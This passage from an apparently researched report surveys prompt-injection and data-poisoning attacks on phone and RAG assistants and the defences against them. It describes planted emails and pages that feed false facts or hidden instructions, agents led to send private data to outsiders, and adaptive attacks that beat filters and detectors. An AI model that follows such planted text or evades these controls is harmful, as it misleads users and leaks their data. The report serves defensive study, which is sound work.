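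Sources seem to matter most for factual questions like the traveller's. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) compared three additions to RAG answers: supporting passages, links between individual statements and their sources, and a list of relevant points the answer had left out. Supporting passages raised trust the most, but only on factual or technical questions. People largely ignored them on subjective questions.

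Both studies measured stated trust, and Li and Aral don't report which devices participants used. A planted page can be harder to spot than the bad links in their experiment, because the link to it works and its content agrees with the answer, as with the false Emirates phone numbers.

### Warnings about doubtful passages

Li and Aral's coloured marks are similar to a warning. Green marked statements with a valid source, and orange marked those that online evidence contradicted. Participants learned what the colours meant before they saw the answers. Each person saw some answers with both colours and others with only orange. With only orange, trust was 0.34 points lower and willingness to share was 0.49 points lower. These were among the largest effects in the experiment, but only about 6% and 8% of the scale's range.

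The orange marks made people doubt the answers more, but didn't make them more careful. Those who saw the marks spent about five seconds less on each page than those who saw a plain AI answer. People rated each answer as a whole, so the ratings don't show whether they doubted only the orange sentences or the sound ones too.

The researchers checked the claims and added the colours by hand, so the experiment measured how people respond to well-placed colours, not whether software can place them correctly. Software that chose the colours by looking for matching web pages could mark a false number green if an attacker had planted it on several pages.

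General cautions seem weaker. In Li and Aral's experiment, an explanation of AI search that listed its benefits and limitations, including the misrepresentation of facts, had no measurable effect on trust. Jones and colleagues told students that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. Most of the unsure students still adopted the adviser's answer, but every group received the caution, so its effect is unknown. Confirmation screens, which ask the user to approve an action, also depend on the user noticing that something is wrong.

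### Spoken answers

Links and coloured marks are harder to use in spoken answers. A listener can't glance back at an earlier sentence and, on a speaker without a screen, can't see where it came from. In the notification attack on Gemini, the false message also came in the same voice as the real ones. *Americans and AI 2026*, a February 2026 survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that about a third of US adults have a smart speaker and that 60% said they read AI search summaries.

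Research on trust in voice assistants doesn't necessarily measure whether listeners catch errors. *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023) compared how different failures affected users' ratings of an assistant's ability, benevolence and integrity. One of the least damaging was an assistant waking up when nobody had called it, which had a more favourable effect than other failures on ratings of ability (a regression coefficient of 0.36) and benevolence (0.24). Some people found it funny as well as irritating. That failure is obvious to the user, unlike a wrong baggage allowance stated in a fluent sentence.

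*Trust-UBA* (2020) used a design that could test detection more directly. Participants answered factual questions, such as the distance between Bariloche and Buenos Aires, with help from a spoken assistant. The researchers led some to expect a good assistant and others a bad one. Participants entered the assistant's reply, their confidence in it and their own final answer. A final answer that differed from the reply would show that the participant had rejected it. However, the project aimed to study how trust shows in people's speech, and participants worked at a screen rather than listening while driving or cooking.

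### Apple's notification summaries

A phone can also mislead its user without an attacker. In late 2024, Apple's notification summaries combined several alerts from one app into a single notification, leaving only a few words for each. T3's *Apple Intelligence news notification summaries have been suspended* compares one summary with the BBC headline behind it. The headline described an angry outburst outside court by Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of a health insurance executive, but the summary falsely read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself".

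The BBC complained to Apple in December 2024 about the iPhone's summaries of news headlines. Willison also records that the same feature shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested". As Willison understood it, a model with 3 billion parameters wrote the summaries on the phone. If so, the phone produced the false text from genuine headlines.

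These errors were hard to catch because the summary replaced the original text on the lock screen. Readers saw a short statement from a trusted news app and had to open the notification to read the original. The BBC could spot the mistake because it knew what it had published. These cases come from real phones, but they don't show how many readers believed the summaries or opened the articles.

Apple first promised an update that would make it clearer when its software had written a notification summary, according to iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment*. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* reports that Apple then turned the summaries off for all news and entertainment apps in a January 2025 test version of iOS 18.3. For other apps, Apple put the summaries in italics, warned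 that they might contain mistakes and let users switch them off from the lock screen.

Turning off the news summaries stopped such false headlines without relying on readers to notice them. The italics and the warning still relied on users to open the original. This reliance matters more for private messages, because no newsroom will notice if the phone wrongly summarizes an airline's email about a changed departure time.

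## Tests of defences that filter, compare or mark retrieved text

Users often miss wrong answers, so developers also try to stop planted text from affecting the answer. Software can filter out suspicious documents, compare documents with one another, or mark retrieved text as data before the model reads it. Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions in outside text. Xu and colleagues found 64 works on attacks, 42 of which cover attacks that start by planting something in the stored texts. Of the 56 works they found on defences, only four concentrate on those texts.

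### Filters that look for planted documents

Some filters look for odd wording by measuring a passage's perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns its words low probability. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) set such a filter to wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts. Their best attack on Google's Gemini 2.0 still succeeded more than 90% of the time. According to Xu and colleagues, many filters assume that planted text stands out, but newer attacks use fluent text that fits the corpus.

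Levi (2026), in *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, looks for odd behaviour in the model instead. "Unsupervised" means that the detector needs no labelled examples of attacks, though it does need texts known to be genuine:

1. The model summarises up to ten different sets of five genuine documents.
2. For each summary, the software records the activity in the model's last layer, the embedding of the summary, and the model's uncertainty about its own words.
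3. The model summarises the set under test. If any of the three measurements falls far outside the range for the genuine sets, the detector raises an alarm.

Levi tested the detector on HotpotQA questions with the PoisonedRAG texts, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It caught 2,010 of the 2,496 sets that contained planted text (80.5%). It did equally well when the model answered the target question instead of writing a summary, so a defender doesn't need to guess which question the attacker is targeting.

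This was a small preliminary study, and it did not measure false alarms. It compared each suspect set with genuine documents about the same question, but a mailbox may hold only two or three emails about the traveller's flight, too few to show what is normal.

### Why a low false-alarm rate can still be too high

Nearly all retrieved texts are genuine, so even a rare mistake can produce more false alarms than true ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a 2026 paper on detecting prompt injection, cites a detector that wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless texts. Suppose a phone runs a detector with that rate over 10,000 emails, five of them planted, and catches 98% of the planted ones. Apart from the 0.5%, these figures are invented. The chance that a flagged email is really planted is

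P(planted given flagged) = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of emails that are planted (0.0005), s is the share of planted emails that the detector catches (0.98), and f is the false-alarm rate (0.005). The result is 0.09. The detector flags about five planted emails and 50 genuine ones, and if the phone hides them all, the traveller may lose the booking confirmation.

The same detector would do even worse on the web. At the rate of 8.1 affected pages per million found in Common Crawl, only about one in 630 of its alarms would be correct. The 0.5% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because *Beyond Pattern Matching* reports a test of only 465 records, of which the detector can have wrongly flagged at most two.

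False alarms can make an assistant much less useful. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) tested a detector with an agent that used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The detector cut the attack success rate from 30% to 6%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 84% to 37%. PromptArmor, a filter described in *MetaPI* (2026), limits such damage by deleting only the passage that a second model identifies as an instruction.

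*AgentShield* (2026) tested two off-the-shelf detectors on 284 attacks in several languages. Both failed outside English, and one of them, Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, missed almost every attack.

### When planted texts fill the context

Another kind of detector ignores the wording and examines the similarity scores of the retrieved documents. A planted text that repeats the user's question may score far above the honest ones, leaving a suspicious gap. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, set a detector of such gaps to a 1% false-alarm rate and counted how many replies containing the attacker's answer it caught:

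| Question set | One planted text in the attack | Five planted texts in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 |
| Natural Questions | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |

The collapse probably occurs because five similar planted texts have similar scores, so no gap appears. A published detection rate therefore means little without the number of planted texts.

### Answers from each document separately

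*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system that has the model answer the question from each document separately and then combines the answers. A planted document can therefore spoil only the answer drawn from it, even though the system doesn't try to recognise planted documents.

For multiple-choice questions, the documents vote. Let k′ be the number of planted documents in the top-k. They push out k′ honest documents, which leaves k − k′ honest ones. If v₁ of these vote for the leading answer and v₂ for the runner-up, the attacker can't change the result when

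v₁ − v₂ > k′

The runner-up gets at most v₂ + k′ votes, even if every planted document votes for it. This guarantee holds whatever the planted documents contain and however much the attacker knows about the system. It protects the answer that most honest documents support, which may still be wrong.

Suppose the system retrieves ten documents about baggage, two of them planted. Of the other eight, six give 23 kg, one gives an outdated 20 kg, and one has no answer. 23 kg leads by five votes, which is more than the number of planted documents, so it must win. Even if both planted documents give 20 kg, the result is 6 to 3. But if only four of the eight gave 23 kg and two gave 20 kg, the planted documents could force a 4–4 tie.

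With three documents, one of them planted, the guarantee holds only if both genuine documents agree. If they both give 23 kg, the margin of 2 is greater than 1, and 23 kg wins by 2 to 1. But if the booking confirmation doesn't mention baggage, 23 kg gets one vote from the airline's page and 30 kg gets one from the stranger's email, so the guarantee fails. It also fails for the departure time, however large k is, because only one genuine email contains it.

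For free-text answers, one version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear often enough. The model then writes a final answer from those keywords alone. In the short-answer tests, a keyword had to appear in at least 20% of the answers, or in three answers if that was fewer. With ten answers, the minimum is two, so a false number found only in a single planted document is dropped. With three answers, the minimum is 0.6, so a keyword from one answer is kept. A phone that retrieves only a few documents would need stricter settings.

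Xiang and colleagues tested the RobustRAG defence on two 7-billion-parameter models with ten web documents, one of them planted. RobustRAG guaranteed a correct answer to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. Answers to the other questions could still be right. With five planted documents out of ten, RobustRAG could not guarantee a correct answer to any question.

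In trials, actual attacks using false facts or planted instructions succeeded at most 15% of the time, down from between 37% and 100%. But the vote protects only the text of the answer. If the model can open web addresses while it reads a stranger's email, it could send data out before the vote.

Having several models read the same documents doesn't give the same protection. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement among models from three companies could reach 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 while nearly 99% of attacks succeeded, because all the models had read the same planted text.

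### The cost of separate answers

For ten documents, RobustRAG's keyword version calls the model eleven times, once per document and once for the final answer. On a data-centre chip, RobustRAG's versions took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. The increase was less than tenfold partly because each call processes only one document.

A phone has less capacity to run calls in parallel. If it writes ten tokens a second and each answer is 30 tokens long, ordinary RAG would take three seconds and 11 calls in a row would take 33 seconds, not counting the time to read the documents. Using three documents would reduce this to four calls and 12 seconds, but a planted document is harder to outvote when there are fewer documents.

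Generating separate answers also works better for some questions than for others. Dahal and Xiong retested an adapted version of the keyword method with one planted text per question. On 100 HotpotQA questions, it removed the attacker's answer from 15 replies but introduced it into 15 others, so the number of replies containing it stayed at 60. On Natural Questions, that number fell from 64 to 42. HotpotQA questions often require facts from two documents, which may explain the difference. The traveller's question about a flight time and a baggage rule also requires facts from two documents. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into parts.

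These totals include replies that mention the false answer only to reject it. TrustRAG, a defence that filters documents and then has the model weigh them against its own knowledge, also left the HotpotQA total at 60. But another language model judged that 11 replies endorsed the false answer, compared with 35 without a defence.

A defence can also look safe because it rarely answers. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) notes that the usual measure counts a refusal as a failed attack, and that none of the papers it reviewed reported refusal rates. Dahal and Xiong could not determine whether TrustRAG's answers remain useful, because their judge was unsure about 147 of its 200 replies to HotpotQA questions when no text had been planted.

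### Marks that separate data from instructions

Spotlighting marks retrieved text as data. In the version that *MetaPI* tested, the software puts a random code before and after each retrieved text and tells the model that anything between the codes is data, never instructions. The code changes with every run, so an attacker who writes an email in advance can't forge it. Other versions insert marks throughout the text or re-encode it.

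Marking takes little computation because it needs no extra model call, but it works only if the model handles marked text as intended. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that no reversible marking can guarantee safety by itself, because for any such marking there could be a model that treats marked text exactly like unmarked text. A guarantee therefore needs either an assumption about the model or limits on its actions that hold even if an attack with planted text succeeds.

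In practice, the benefit varies from model to model. The *Tool Result Parsing* paper compared spotlighting with simply repeating the user's request:

| Model | Attack success without defence | With spotlighting | With the request repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 22% | 13% | 12% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 30% | 25% | 17% |

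Unlike the detector, spotlighting hardly reduced the number of tasks the models completed when there was no attack, and on gpt-oss-120b the number rose. But *AgentShield* found that spotlighting did not help or made matters worse on three of four models. *PARSE* (2026) adds that spotlighting works against obvious injections but gives the model no useful signal when the planted text reads like the rest of the document.

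Shi and colleagues had more success with a warning placed after the retrieved text, which told Gemini 2.0 not to reveal private information. In a test where an attacker tried to steal a passport number through a calendar tool, the warning cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 100% to 10.8%. But such a warning could also stop the assistant from giving the number to an airline when a traveller wants it to.

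A warning about false facts made one model more likely to endorse them. When Dahal and Xiong told the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, the share of replies endorsing the attacker's answer rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. They didn't tell the model which evidence was unreliable.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI puts its own instructions first, followed by the app developer's, the user's and then text from tools such as web search. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranking one.

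In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two instructions conflict. For example, a developer might forbid the model to reveal a PIN, while another model writes messages designed to extract it. A short program checks whether GPT-5 Mini obeyed the higher-ranking instruction, and training reinforces the replies that pass.

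The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the model, with bonuses for success. The testers could revise their messages after each failure:

| System | Tasks in which the tester succeeded | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| After training, with a monitor that checks replies | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

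The stranger who emails the traveller can't see the replies or revise a message in this way. But these tasks were much simpler than managing a real mailbox. The training also made the model slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where the share of its replies that beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of successful attacks paired with safe responses. Shi and colleagues report that attacks prepared against Gemini 2.0 then succeeded 18% of the time, down from 92%. But when they prepared new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the strongest succeeded in 53.6% of trials with an email tool and 94.6% with a calendar tool. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the model may be less able to resist attacks in unfamiliar settings. Adding the warning cut the success rate with the calendar tool from 94.6% to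 6.2%. None of these tests included the safeguards that surround the model in Google's products.

Adaptive attacks, which take account of the defence they face, have often succeeded far more than published figures suggested. Mohanty and colleagues report one that succeeded 62% of the time against a defence with a published figure of 1%. The same attack succeeded 56% of the time without any defence. Xu and colleagues found few defences that researchers had tested with adaptive attacks. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), a defence for web search, withstood such an attack, although its developers designed the attack themselves.

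### Developers' figures for newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published attack success rates for several models released in 2026. The figures below come from VentureBeat, The Decoder and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, three versions | Instructions hidden in outside content | 2.94% to 3.77% |
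| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |

TechRepublic also reports a rate of about 0.05% for one version of GPT-5.6, but that figure covers attacks typed by the user, not instructions in retrieved text. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 depend heavily on the task and the number of attempts. Operating a screen is the task closest to what a phone assistant does when it taps through other apps, and an attacker can try repeatedly by sending more emails.

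Newer models do better. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 5.5%. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far, 2.6%, and Opus 5 later improved on it. Passing all 129 browsing tests doesn't prove that Opus 5 is immune, because a model that fails 2% of the time would still pass 129 independent tests in a row about 7% of the time. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

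### Finding the document behind a bad answer

If a planted document gets past these defences, tracing can help find it. Xu and colleagues describe two methods. RAG-Forensics traces a malicious answer back to the passages responsible, and *Who Taught the Lie?* uses signals from the search and the answer to score how responsible each stored text is for the answer.

A simpler method is to remove documents from the context and ask the question again. Dahal and Xiong did this for 90 questions from the Natural Questions dataset where five planted texts had introduced the attacker's answer. When they removed all five, the attacker's answer disappeared in 87 cases. But removing one document at a time might not expose the planted texts, because a single one was almost always enough to produce the false answer, and four would remain.

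Giving the model each document on its own avoids this problem but requires one call per document. In the traveller's case, only the call with the stranger's email would return the 30 kg allowance. The user could then delete that email before it affected another answer.

Tracing begins only once someone suspects an answer is wrong, and it can't recover data the assistant has already sent. The phone would also need to keep a record of the texts behind each answer, which would create another store of private data to protect.

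### Which attacks each defence addresses

The LightRAG paper cites a system that checks for both planted instructions and false facts. It reliably blocked planted instructions but struggled to detect a changed name or value in an otherwise genuine text.

| Defence | False content | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Levi's detector and the score-gap detector | Tested, with many misses in some conditions | Not tested |
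| Detectors of instructions | No | Yes, but with false alarms and weak results outside English |
| RobustRAG | Yes, if enough honest documents agree | Yes, for the text of the answer |
| Spotlighting | No | Sometimes |
| Instruction-ranking training | No | Yes, but not completely |
| Tracing | After a wrong answer | After a wrong answer, but too late to stop a theft |

None of these tests ran on a phone. The detector and voting experiments used models with at least 7 billion parameters, and the developers' figures are for cloud models.

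The closest evidence comes from Google's updated classifier for Gemini, the Apple filters that RSAC bypassed, and the stricter checks Wu and colleagues added to an Android agent that relied on a cloud model.

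## Limits on what an assistant can read, send and do

Filters, marks and training make a model harder to steer, but some planted text still gets through. Developers can limit what the assistant could do if the model followed that text. OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, has moved towards this approach in its latest list of AI risks. According to the commentary *OWASP’s 2026 LLM Top 10*, the list opens by advising developers to build a system in which a fooled model breaks nothing important, instead of trying to build a model that nobody can fool.

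Ordinary software can enforce these limits outside the model, so the wording of a planted email can't change them. Apple's *Secure your app*, a talk from its 2026 developer conference, recommends such fixed rules as a baseline because developers can check them more easily than a model's behaviour. Mathematical proofs support some of the limits and test results support others, but many rest on expert judgement.

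### What the assistant can read

A permission check decides which texts a search may return to a given user, and it can leak data if it runs only after the search. Some systems search everybody's texts first and then remove those the user may not see. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, cites a study in which this order still exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of the basic queries. In another study, the database applied the check during the search, and leakage between customers fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. Checking first can also improve the answers. If the search returns three texts (k = 3) and the software then removes two, the model has only one left to work from.

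OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* gives similar advice without test results. It recommends indexes that take permissions into account, strict partitions between groups of users, and tamper-proof logs of what the system retrieves.

A conversation with several people needs a stricter check. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that the system retrieve only documents that every participant may read. Other documents never reach the model, so they can't leak into its replies. The paper describes this protection as provable, but it depends on the permissions being correct. On a phone, this rule would have kept the user's own messages out of the group invitation in Apple's party demonstration.

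Permission checks work better for a clinic's shared database than for a personal mailbox. The traveller is entitled to read the stranger's email because it was addressed to them, so the check lets it through. Mu and colleagues make the same point about companies, where an attacker without special privileges can plant instructions in a document that every employee is allowed to open.

Keeping a separate index for each app would reduce the damage that planted text can do. The assistant would search only mail to answer a question about mail, so a planted email could not make it retrieve bank records unless the software let the model open a second index. But the assistant could not answer questions that need both mail and bank records. Android Developers' *Mitigate prompt injection attacks* recommends a similar restriction within apps. Even if an app has permission to read the user's contacts,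 it should give the model only a tool that finds one contact by name, not access to the whole list.

Apple suggests redaction, in which software replaces sensitive details with a placeholder before the model reads the text. The model can't reveal details it never received, but this protection is complete only if the software recognises every sensitive detail. In Apple's framework, the replacement also lasts for only one call to the model, so the developer must repeat it at each step or save the altered text.

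Users can turn off the assistant's access to notifications so that a planted message can't enter the context through them, but the assistant then can't read messages aloud to a driver. A setting that only hides message text on the lock screen may not be enough, because it controls what the screen displays rather than what the assistant can read.

### What can leave the phone

Of the ways an assistant can send data out, automatic loading is the simplest to block. An assistant that displays no images from the web and opens links only when the user taps them would have blocked the last step of the GeminiJack attack. The user might still tap a link whose address contains private data, so the software also needs to check links or remove them.

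A developer can go further and let the assistant contact only approved destinations, which is stricter than checking a site's reputation. After the calendar attack, Google made Gemini check web addresses against Safe Browsing, its database of dangerous sites. SafeBreach found that ordinary sites tend to pass this check once they have behaved harmlessly for a while, and that Gemini did not ask the user before following a redirect to another site. A reputation database records whether a site has been dangerous, not whether it should receive this user's data. A list of approved destinations specifies which sites may receive the data, but every address the phone is sent to must be checked against it, including redirects. An approved site can still leak data if strangers can read what the assistant posts there.

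Software can also scan outgoing text for card numbers or booking references. It will catch an exact copy but may miss a paraphrase. A more reliable method is to record where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.

### Confirmation that the user can perceive

Some tasks require the assistant to send a message or make a payment, so the software can't block every outgoing channel, but it can ask the user first.

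Apple describes two ways to ask the user before an assistant acts. In an app's own assistant, the developer can add a check that always runs after the model chooses a tool and before the tool starts. If the user declines, the tool never runs. For actions that apps offer to Siri, the phone estimates the risk from the type of action and the current state of the system, and asks the user only when the risk is high.

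The current state matters because a harmless action can prepare a later attack. In Apple's example, a planted instruction could make the model write the attacker's text in a timer's label, and that text would enter the context again when the user asked for a list of timers.

These mechanisms guarantee a confirmation question, but the user also has to understand it. In the notification attack on Gemini, the confirmation check accepted a "yes" to a question the user had not noticed. SafeBreach concludes that companies must track every channel between the assistant and the user, including output the user may not notice.

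One remedy is to have ordinary software, rather than the model, write the confirmation question from the actual details of the action. A driver would hear the whole question in their own language, for example, "Send your booking confirmation to an address you have never written to?" The software would accept only a reply to that question, and could postpone riskier actions until the driver can look at the screen. This design follows from the Gemini attack, but SafeBreach did not test how many bad requests it would help users catch.

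Approval requests protect users less when they are frequent. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, warns that people who must constantly approve actions may start saying yes to everything. He adds that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack when tired from jet lag.

Apple also lets developers require the user to unlock the phone before an action runs. For Siri actions based on Apple's templates, a developer can make the default rule stricter but not weaker. Requiring an unlock protects against someone who picks up a locked phone, but not against a planted email that the assistant reads after the owner has unlocked the phone.

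### CaMeL: planning before reading

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. One plans the task and uses tools but never sees outside text, while the other reads outside text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on this idea and also tracks where each piece of data came from.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Willison explains how CaMeL handles this request:

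1. The planning model reads only the request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program, fetches the email and labels it untrusted. The planning model never sees the text.
3. The reading model extracts Bob's address. It must return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address untrusted as well, because it came from the email.
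5. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter checks the recipient against the user's rules. If the address is a known, trusted one, it sends the message. Otherwise it can ask the user.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The program has no step that forwards the inbox, so the instruction can't make this happen. The attacker might still get the reading model to return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design didn't protect against this, but in CaMeL the check in step 5 stops the message unless the user approves it.

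The guarantee about the program's steps is called control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it to mean that the assistant can only follow a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text can affect which planned branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) supports the data tracking with a formal theory, in which changes to untrusted data can't influence any value that passes a test for trusted data. This theory only covers a model of the system, so a product would also need correct labels, sensible rules and an interpreter without mistakes.

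Using separate models for reading and planning could also help protect privacy on a phone. Willison notes that the reading model can be much less powerful than the planning model, so it might run on the phone while a cloud model does the planning. The cloud provider would then see the user's request but not the email.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's planning model must write code for results it has not seen, so it needs a description of each tool's output in advance, and it can't change the plan when something unexpected appears. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks and found that CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

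*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports a larger gap. CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, though SecureClaw's developers ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have affected its score. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but this is weaker evidence than the proof, because 629 trials could miss an attack that rarely works.

### Successors in 2026

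Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, as they do in Gemini. In their test, a central agent obtained job applicants' details from a database agent and passed a summary to a messaging agent. The summary contained a planted instruction from the database. Although all three agents used CaMeL, the messaging agent treated everything from the central agent as a trusted request, so it emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

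The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends requests and data between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark with 949 attacks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers caution that stronger attacks might have succeeded.

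Agents that operate a screen pose a different problem, because they normally look at the screen before choosing each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planning model prepare for many possible screens in advance. Their plans average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four in CaMeL's plans for an earlier benchmark of simpler tools. On a benchmark of desktop tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

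An attacker can still influence which branch such a plan takes. If the plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, for example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can lead the agent to the attacker's site. Rules about data help less here than with email, because a click can close a notice or open a malicious page, depending on where it lands.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole plan before any tool runs. Their software converts the program into a map of its possible steps and tests the map against rules. One of their example rules covers payments:

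always: send money → not (recipient untrusted or amount untrusted)

If a plan breaks a rule, the software shows the planning model how the plan broke it, and the model produces another plan. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

These systems are still research projects. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* states that no version of CaMeL is ready for everyday products, and that mainstream agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI have not adopted the approach. Sophos recommends controls already available outside the model, including filters on outgoing traffic and human approval.

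### Why a false answer gets through

Suppose the traveller asks an assistant protected by all these measures for the baggage allowance. The plan is to search the mail, extract the allowance and display it. The search finds the stranger's email, which the traveller has permission to read. The reading model extracts the false figure of 30 kg, and the assistant displays it. The plan has run as written, nothing has left the phone, and no risky action needed confirmation.

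CaMeL would label the 30 kg figure untrusted, but it would give the airline's 23 kg figure the same label if that also came from an email. A rule against displaying untrusted values would then hide the correct answer too.

The assistant can instead show where the answer came from. It might say, "An email from a sender you don't know gives 30 kg", and display the sentence from the email. If the answer is spoken, the assistant has to say the source aloud. Ordinary software should take the sender's name from the mail record, because a steered model can attribute the attacker's words to someone else, as Gemini did in the notification attack.

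A quotation spares the user from opening the source, which few people do. But it shows only that the source contains the claim, not that the claim is true, and users may trust the claim anyway. Displaying conflicting sources together, such as the airline's 23 kg beside the stranger's 30 kg, may help more, but only if the search has found both.

### Guidance for developers

In August, OWASP (2026) published its latest list of the ten main risks for LLM applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still first. Excessive agency, which means giving an AI system too much power to act, is third, and misinformation is seventh. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the ranking still rests mainly on a community vote, although OWASP also analysed real incidents for the first time and found that the incidents did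 not always match the vote.

| Subject | Android Developers | Apple | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Minimum permissions and narrow tools | Remove sensitive details before the model reads them | Permission-aware indexes and strict partitions |
| Outside text | Mark it as untrusted | Mark it, but expect this to fail sometimes | Accept only trusted sources and look for hidden text |
| Risky actions | Always ask the user | Ask according to risk, and require unlocking for some actions | Ranks excessive agency third |
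| False answers | Check the form of the output | Not covered in the security talk | Ranks misinformation seventh |

Android advises developers to always ask the user before the assistant sends a message, makes a purchase or changes a setting, which is stricter than Apple's design for Siri. This rule is easy to check, but users will see more questions and may stop reading them. Apple's approach leads to fewer questions, but it depends on risk ratings that the company assigns internally.

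OWASP advises accepting data only from trusted sources. That works for a company's own handbook but not for a mailbox, which is meant to receive messages from strangers as well.

False answers get the least attention. Android's guidance suggests checking that a summary has the expected length and contains no unexpected commands, but a summary with the wrong baggage allowance would pass both checks. Android Developers' *Mitigate AI risks in your app* makes app developers responsible for safeguards on actions, so protection may vary between apps on the same phone.

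### Do strict limits make an assistant useless?

People want an assistant that can read a message and act on it. But if a tenant tells the phone to do whatever the landlord's latest email asks, a planning model that can't read the email can't plan the steps. Foerster and colleagues describe such tasks as a fundamental limitation of the two-model approach. Xu and colleagues also note that access and privacy controls commonly make RAG systems slower, less useful or worse at finding text.

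One reply is that some tasks are too risky to offer. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. Their designs prevent an assistant from carrying out arbitrary tasks, and they consider the added security worth that limit. This is convincing for a bank, whose customers don't need an assistant that follows instructions in payment references, but less so for a general phone assistant, which people buy to handle many kinds of request.

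With better models, these limits may also cause fewer tasks to fail. CaMeL's losses were smaller with the two strongest models in the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, which suggests that some tasks fail because the planner writes a poor program. But a better planner won't help with the landlord's email, because the information it needs is in text it isn't allowed to read.

The limits can also vary with the task. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises giving assistants read-only access where possible and requiring approval before they send external emails, delete data or make financial changes. This rule would barely affect the traveller, because an assistant only needs to read to answer a question about baggage. The tenant would have to approve each action, which is slower but still possible.

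### Applying the limits to a banking assistant

Suppose a bank's app includes an assistant that answers questions about spending and pays bills. As in the bunq test, a stranger can send a customer a tiny payment with an instruction in the reference. The bank could add these measures in turn:

| Measure | Risk that remains | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| The database returns only the customer's own records | The stranger's payment is one of those records | Tests on other systems |
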